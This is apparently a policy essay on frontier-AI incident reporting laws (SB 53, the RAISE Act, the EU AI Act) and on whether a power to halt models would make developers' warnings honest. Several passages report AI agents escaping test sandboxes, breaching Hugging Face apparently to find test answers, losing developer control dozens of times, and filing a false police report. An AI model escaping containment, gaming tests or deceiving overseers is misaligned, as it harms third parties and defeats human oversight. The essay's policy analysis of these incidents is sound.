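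Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to Axios that someone assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter. She would prefer this to making public release the main checkpoint, because commercial pressure will tend to rush anything that has to happen before a launch. In his essay of 10 June, Amodei had asked for a formal government power "to block or deter deployment" after a third party has found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would create such a power.

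Until one of the proposed laws passes, a developer has to guess what officials will do. The closest thing to a public standard was the rule described to Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos must go through the government, but no published test defines that level.

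## Does a duty to report help if nobody can stop the model?

A reporting duty makes a developer's messages more believable, because the developer risks a fine if it lies or stays silent. But the duty doesn't give officials any new way to act on what they learn. It can still help if the information reaches people who can respond without controlling the developer, such as network defenders, investors or a court. Whether the information reaches them depends on what the developer has to report and who may read the report.

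### What California requires

The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, contains four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this kills or injures somebody.
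- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures somebody.
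- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

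SB 53 requires an incident report only after serious harm has happened, except in cases of deception, so OpenAI didn't have to file one when it found that Astra met its Critical threshold.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have another duty that comes closer to a danger notification. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, so a finding made just after one summary could take three months to reach the state. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model, but they can wait until the day they release it.

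The attorney general can sue these large developers for up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report an incident, make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or break their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services any power to delay or withdraw a model.

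SB 53 therefore addresses one fault in danger notifications but not the other. A large developer now risks a fine if it falsely reassures the state, so its reports aren't cheap talk in the game theorists' sense. But the threat of a fine works only if somebody can discover the lie, and SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model itself. Evidence of a lie would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority.

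The public will learn little from the reports. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting 1 January 2027, it must produce a yearly summary of the incidents for the legislature and governor, but the first one has no fixed date. CalMatters notes that the summary will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models were involved.

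Confidential reports could still help an office that handles emergencies. Developers file them through a portal run with the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the center also gives local public bodies free membership in a network for sharing cyber threat information. If a developer reported that its model could break into water systems, the office could warn the utilities.

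California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists how legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and made the internal-use assessments confidential. They also limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, which mattered within a year.

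### The attack that SB 53 missed

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and apparently chose Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

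California said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The exclusion better fits an April test of Anthropic's Mythos, because a researcher had challenged that model to break out of an isolated system.

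The state had a stronger case on other parts of the definition. It isn't obvious that a model "deceives" its developer by exploiting a flaw in the developer's network, and SB 53 doesn't define deceptive techniques or specify how much greater the risk of catastrophe must appear. A reporting duty with terms this vague leaves the developer to make the first judgement, much as a voluntary safety framework does.

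The public learned of the breach anyway when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility days later. That was probably sooner than SB 53 would have required a report, which the public could not have read. But OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it seems, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it, a question no state or federal official could answer.

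In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered an incident in which another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub, if the post exposed nobody's secrets.

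OpenAI's request suggests that a developer can prefer a legal duty to report over voluntary disclosure. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. A law would stop any company from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet.

California has since taken smaller steps. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Nine days later he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Better auditors could make developers' reports easier to check, but neither auditing law, as Xinhua describes them, requires more incidents to be reported.

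### Are safety frameworks now binding?

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which had been voluntary. The first public dispute over this duty came within six weeks.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's answer that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, so it denied breaking the California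 law.

OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes, backed by its internal experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

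Critics don't have to show bad faith, because SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for breaking a framework. The harder problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests. A court could overrule the company's interpretation, but it would still be enforcing a standard the company set for itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law required little more of companies than a safety plan of their choice and honesty about whether they follow it.

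The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials found no violation or never examined the complaint, so the case is a poor guide to how strictly California will enforce developers' promises.

OpenAI's promises in its Preparedness Framework may also matter less in future. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, its document on legal compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If California decides that SB 53 makes only the newer document binding, OpenAI could break a promise in the older one without violating that part of the law. It could still be fined for materially misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

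### What the attorney general did about the July attack

Although the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into it. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which the legislature wrote for AI.

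According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state therefore learned of these incidents through an investigation rather than through incident reports. If developers had been required to report every serious escape from testing, the state could have learned sooner.

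Even a subpoena did not get the state everything it wanted. Bonta alleges that OpenAI mostly supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. A company spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

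Bonta wants damages and a court order to make OpenAI stop its riskiest practices. If he wins, California will have restrained a frontier developer even though its AI law gives it no power to do so. That would be an exception to the claim that nobody can act on a disclosure, but a slow one. Bonta took about four months to file, and he still has to prove his case. An order might also come too late, after the developer has replaced the model.

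Four days before Bonta, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents the press had already reported. In one, an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits could not have based such a case on reports filed under SB 53, because they would have had no right to see them.

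### New York and the European Union

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office can write more detailed rules.

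The two laws are similar in most other respects. They require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the December 2025 version allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and doesn't let private citizens sue. New York will get its information faster than California, but it won't gain the power to stop a model.

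The European Union has binding authority over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict the sale of its model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

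The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra. The European Commission could have tried to restrict Astra in Europe, but it doesn't appear to have used that power against any model by early December. The Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

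In these talks, a provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make them legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. A developer that says it will hold a model back until it has better safeguards could therefore be legally required to do so. The AI Office can also demand access to the model and test it, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's description.

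| Law | Who hears of an incident | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Can the authority stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
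| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one |

Like export controls, withdrawal from the market doesn't stop the developer from training and testing models internally, and the July attack came from such a test.

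### What disclosure has done in other fields

Supporters of reporting laws can argue that disclosure changes a company's behaviour through customers, investors and journalists even if the regulator does nothing. Economists have tested this idea in fields with much longer records than AI.

Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limit on releases. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half.

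The factories supply these figures themselves, so part of the fall might not be real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. For some chemicals, the factories reported large reductions that the readings did not match. The paper also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often don't fit this pattern, and neither did the reports for lead and nitric acid, which are both heavily regulated. These findings are a good reason not to judge a reporting law by the reports alone, though they don't prove dishonesty.

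Data-breach laws are a closer parallel, since they make a company admit a failure of its own security. American states adopted these laws in different years, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states before and after adoption. Using consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. The effect is modest, and the data leave out victims who never filed a report. But these laws require companies to notify the people whose data was stolen, and those people can watch their accounts or freeze their credit.

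The most famous result comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene.

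The evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital is now weak. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined it using better hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Customers may still have responded to the grades.

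### Would it work for AI?

These results give only limited support to AI reporting laws. The effects were smaller or less certain than early enthusiasts expected, and all three kinds of disclosure reached people outside government. Investors could see which companies polluted, consumers received letters about their own data, and diners could read a restaurant's grade before they sat down. Investors and customers can't react to a confidential report sent to the California government. An anonymous yearly summary won't help them much either, because it won't identify the companies involved.

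The other fields don't clearly show what disclosure achieves without authority either. A health inspector who grades a restaurant can also close it, and the EPA regulates many of the chemicals in its inventory under other laws. Companies may have changed their behavior partly because they expected the published figures to bring stricter enforcement. If so, the studies overstate what disclosure would achieve on its own.

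The parts of SB 53 that produce public documents are a better match. Anyone can compare a published safety framework with what the developer does, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But no outsider could measure the model's autonomy well enough to settle the resulting dispute, which again shows the need for independent measurements like those from the air monitors. In July, Hugging Face happened to provide an outside check when it caught the intrusion before OpenAI knew where it had come from. No outsider would be in a position to catch a failure inside a developer's own network.

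Publicity has prompted action in AI, but no court has yet ordered a developer to change anything. After Hugging Face and OpenAI described the July attack, the attorney general investigated and sued, and OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law. The lawsuits may make other companies less willing to describe their failures voluntarily, since the plaintiffs quote what companies have disclosed. That is an argument for compulsory disclosure, because a developer can't avoid a lawsuit by keeping quiet if silence is itself a violation.

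Some of the information should stay secret, because it could help attackers or, as in Ding's model, prompt a rival to speed up. Secrecy does little harm when the agency that gets the report can repair the problem or warn those at risk. It does more harm when the only remedy is to stop using the AI model, because an agency that cannot order this may need the public to pressure the developer.

California could compromise by treating AI incidents like data breaches, where a company can tell customers what a thief took without explaining how to break in again. Once a developer has fixed the flaw, the state could publish the developer's name, the model and the kind of incident while keeping the technical details confidential. SB 53 currently requires much less public disclosure, and the state decided that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not have to be reported.

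## Would a power to stop models make warnings more honest?

A power to stop models would let officials act on a warning, but it would also give developers a reason not to send one. A developer that could have its product stopped for reporting a danger may put off tests, interpret the results generously or define the threshold narrowly. People who call danger notifications cheap talk usually conclude that governments need binding authority. That conclusion is much stronger if officials can learn about a danger without relying on the developer to report it honestly.

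### What happened when honesty was expensive

Anthropic has already tried something similar on itself. Under its old policy, it might have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself, that he and his colleagues knew such a declaration "could be extremely damaging to the company", and that he saw little benefit to the public in return. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects its risk assessments to be more honest now that no conclusion triggers a pause.

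This account suits Karnofsky's case for dropping the pause, but it also casts some doubt on his own employer's earlier assessments, which makes it more believable. GovAI points out that the old policy's exception for reckless rivals would have distorted judgement in another way. Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the risk, even if it added a lot, so that it could use the exception.

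Later events fit Karnofsky's prediction, though they are weak evidence. Within nine months of dropping the pause, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, but a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though its framework called for a halt, but only once it judged its safeguards ready.

A company can understate a danger without lying. Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a company that would lose a great deal by reporting that its model had crossed one can sincerely convince itself that it hadn't.

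### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in a finished model. If it tells the government, officials halt the release and the developer loses V, the profit it would have made. If it conceals the finding, it earns V but faces a probability p that officials find out and fine it F. Concealing is more profitable on average when V is greater than p × F.

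With V at $100 million and p at 0.2, F must exceed $500 million to make honesty the better choice. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured V or p for a real model. At the same p, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter concealment only when the developer stood to gain less than $200,000. The European Union's maximum fine, which could reach hundreds of millions of euros for a large developer, is at least the right order of magnitude.

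A power to stop models creates the temptation to conceal a danger, because without that power an honest warning could not lead to an official order that blocks sales. But the power also increases the punishment for concealment. If officials discover the danger before release, they can halt the model, so the developer loses V as well as paying F. Concealment is then profitable only when (1 − p) × V is greater than p × F.

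| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the developer keeps its profit | Fine needed if officials halt the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $500 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $111 million | $11 million |

A fine of about $1 million would be enough only if officials could halt the model and had a 99 per cent chance of catching the developer in time. California's officials don't have the power to halt a model.

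V also depends on whether the government halts rivals' models. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million would go to competitors that keep selling while the honest developer waits. If the government also halts competitors' equally dangerous models, the honest developer loses only $40 million, and the fine needed at a 20 per cent chance of detection falls from $500 million to $200 million. Testing every frontier developer to the same standard therefore reduces how much money a developer loses by being honest, and also makes lies easier to catch.

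The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the risk of lawsuits, all of which give a company reason to be honest. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the people who run the tests may not profit from a release.

### Catching a developer that stays silent

Independent testing raises p directly. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes that developers regularly hire an outside evaluator, starting within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Under this requirement, a developer could no longer avoid bad news by putting off the test.

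An evaluator that depends on the developer for its income shares the developer's incentive, but more weakly. Anthropic worries that companies will shop around for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government examine every developer itself at first. If private verifiers later took over some of the work, their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

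Employees can also reveal a concealed result. Suppose ten people know about it and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Combined with an outside test that has a 20 per cent chance of finding the danger, this raises p to 52 per cent and cuts the fine needed from $500 million with the test alone to about $192 million. In practice, colleagues who all fear being sacked will probably all keep quiet. Anthropic's framework would ban contracts that restrict good-faith reports and retaliation against people who make them.

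Records help too, because they let investigators discover a lie later. According to Rep. Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill, which House members proposed in July, would require incident reporting and preservation of forensic records.

Penalties for false statements raise F. Anthropic would make fines grow with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations, and would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about tests and compliance. These rules wouldn't catch a developer that honestly reports a generous reading of an ambiguous result, or one that meets a threshold it drew too narrowly.

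ARI addresses narrow thresholds by having the regulator set minimum standards for every safety framework. Each framework would have to state when the developer notifies federal authorities of danger, so notification would become a legal duty subject to a minimum standard. ARI's rules for reporting on automated AI research would also bar penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. This protects developers from fines, but an order to halt a model can cost them as much.

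### Who would decide, and on what proof?

The trigger for a halt matters as much as the size of the fines. A developer can avoid a halt by staying silent if the trigger is its own warning, but silence offers much less protection if the trigger is an outsider's finding.

Anthropic's June framework lists four violations that could lead an agency to act:

- The developer has not completed and published its required reports or independent evaluation.
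- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The first three violations are well chosen, since penalizing them discourages developers from avoiding scrutiny. The fourth partly recreates the problem, because a developer that admits a catastrophic risk in its own assessment gives the agency a reason to act against it.

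The framework offers legislators several safeguards against overreach, which they can combine. Under one, the agency has to ask a court for any remedy, though it might impose a provisional one in an emergency. Another bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This protects developers from officials who exaggerate a danger, but it also prevents officials from acting on a danger they notice and a qualified evaluator has missed.

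In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to legislators. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes its terms. An evaluator that found a qualifying danger would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal body could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic, which lost two models to a sudden government order in June, has an obvious interest in this provision, but the provision would also make clear which agency was responsible.

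TechSpot mocks the draft's thresholds for letting through a model that might kill 49 people. Any numerical limit is open to this complaint. A more practical problem is that nobody can forecast the damage from an unreleased model precisely enough to distinguish $900 million from $1.1 billion, so a developer and an evaluator could honestly disagree about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 15 October, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a "serious risk" (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). Here too a judge would decide, but the language is looser, and the excerpts Rozen quotes give no figure for how serious the risk must be.

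OpenAI's June blueprint would require CAISI to test models before release but would not let it block them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that a developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The blueprint relies on liability for severe harm as a backstop, without defining "severe risk". This gives a developer less reason to hide a danger, because no test result can block a release, but officials who find a danger can do little before the harm occurs.

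OpenAI's public position has since moved somewhat. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. It still pointed Congress to the June blueprint and did not propose giving an agency the power to order a stop.

ARI would give senior officials in named offices an emergency power to halt a model's development, internal use or release when it poses a danger that existing standards can't handle. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

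| Proposal | What can trigger a halt | Who decides | Proof required | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June framework | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency or a court, depending on the option | One of the four violations | Approval beforehand or fast review afterwards |
| Anthropic, October draft | An evaluator's finding that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Evidence presented by the Commerce Department | A judge rules before any block |
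| OpenAI, June blueprint | Nothing, though CAISI must test the model | The developer | None | Liability after severe harm |
| ARI, emergency power | A danger that the standards in force don't address | Senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Needed to keep an order in force beyond 72 hours |

The timing of court review determines who is harmed by delay. Anthropic's October draft would keep a model available until the government wins, while ARI's plan would keep it offline during the judge's review, with the order lapsing if no ruling comes within a fixed period. If a model could do harm within days, only ARI's order would reliably come in time.

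### What Congress is considering

By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, a bipartisan group was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies would be able to challenge a block in federal court. Congress left for its pre-election break soon afterwards, and as of late October Rozen reported no further progress.

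Three newer proposals were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who tests models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|---|
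| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | It could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order |

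The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republicans proposed the first version in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), set the catastrophic risk thresholds at 50 casualties or $1 billion, the same ones Anthropic used in October. The analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* called it "still a visibility bill at heart", though it included an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, the Republican lead sponsor of the July bill, is not formally on the revised one.

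The three proposals would affect honesty differently. Under MONITOR, a developer that skips a test gets no approval, so it gains nothing by delaying, but it still has a reason to present its results as favorably as possible. SAFE AI would make concealment hardest, because government staff would test models before both internal use and release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. FRONTIER is the least demanding, and without binding standards a developer would struggle to know which findings would lead to a block.

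None of the three is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### Objections to a stopping power

One objection is that a president could use the power to punish a company for political reasons. Critics already suspected that motive behind the Fable 5 order, which, as Just Security notes, the government did not publish. But the order also supports the case for a statute, because it shows that officials can improvise a power to stop models even without a statute. A law could make them publish their reasons, apply one standard to models with equivalent capabilities and defend their evidence before a judge.

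Those safeguards work better against unfair orders than against favouritism. A judge can reject a weak case against a company the president dislikes, but usually can't make officials bring a strong case against one he likes. Leaving state laws in force helps against favouritism, since state officials don't answer to the president.

Officials may also be wrong, as Anthropic thought they were about Fable 5. Mistakes are likely whenever tests can't show how dangerous a model is, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR, a doubtful model stays off the market until the developer has made its case, whereas the model can be released if the government must first prove the danger.

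Neither rule is right for every danger. A halt that costs $100 million is worth ordering if it removes more than a 10 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage, but a judge who requires the damage to be more likely than not would refuse to order it unless the chance was above 50 per cent. ARI's "substantial evidence" test may avoid this problem. In American administrative law, the phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, which is less than proving it more likely than not.

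Short orders and narrow remedies also reduce the harm from mistakes. Anthropic argued in its letter to Newsom that requiring a "kill switch" for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance", and that disabling a single AI agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective. A narrow remedy makes sense when the source of the danger is known, but it would do little about a model that any user could turn into a weapon.

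The Constitution also sets limits. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it protects more, they expect courts to allow a system of approval before release if it has proper procedures. An order forbidding researchers to publish their findings would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The law is far from settled, since the best-known case about software as speech, over an encryption program called Snuffle, never reached the Supreme Court.

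Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts won't let an agency claim such an important power on its own. The fast court review that Anthropic and ARI propose would therefore help a power to stop models survive a legal challenge, and would also protect developers from abuse of that power.

### Would a narrow emergency power be enough?

Some legislators and advocates would limit the power to emergencies. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes SAFE AI's version as a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

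A power this narrow gives most developers little reason to hide anything. If only one notice in twenty led to a halt, the average developer in the earlier example would expect to lose $5 million by being honest, and a fine of $25 million with a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter concealment. But a developer that knows its model is dangerous enough to qualify would expect to lose the full $100 million by reporting it, so an emergency power alone would tempt the developers with the most dangerous models to stay silent.

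It would also leave many notices without direct legal effect. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, the model was unreleased and under new controls, so officials would have had trouble proving that severe harm was imminent. They would have had a better case at the start of September, but only two days to prepare it before the release. Britain's AI Security Institute had already run short of time to test Astra as an agent. If an agency started testing only when a notice arrived, it might have to go to court with little besides the developer's account.

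Officials could still use the power as leverage. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 in June without an order, two weeks after Anthropic received one. An emergency power set out in law would give developers a similar reason to comply with requests, and they would know roughly what officials could do if they refused.

ARI proposes to solve the shortage of evidence by placing government examiners in each company before any emergency. They would have to report an imminent danger immediately, and their findings could support an emergency order. The developer would then gain less by softening its notice, because the notice would be only one piece of evidence among several. A narrow power would probably be enough to make the most serious notices matter if examiners were in place. Otherwise, the power would depend on honest notices from the developers with the most to lose.

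SAFE AI would create the same combination, but possibly in the wrong order. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the evaluators are among those measures, developers would face the threat of a halt during that time while the government still relied largely on voluntary testing and on what developers chose to tell it. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could fill part of the gap if they report to the government as well as to the companies that hire them.
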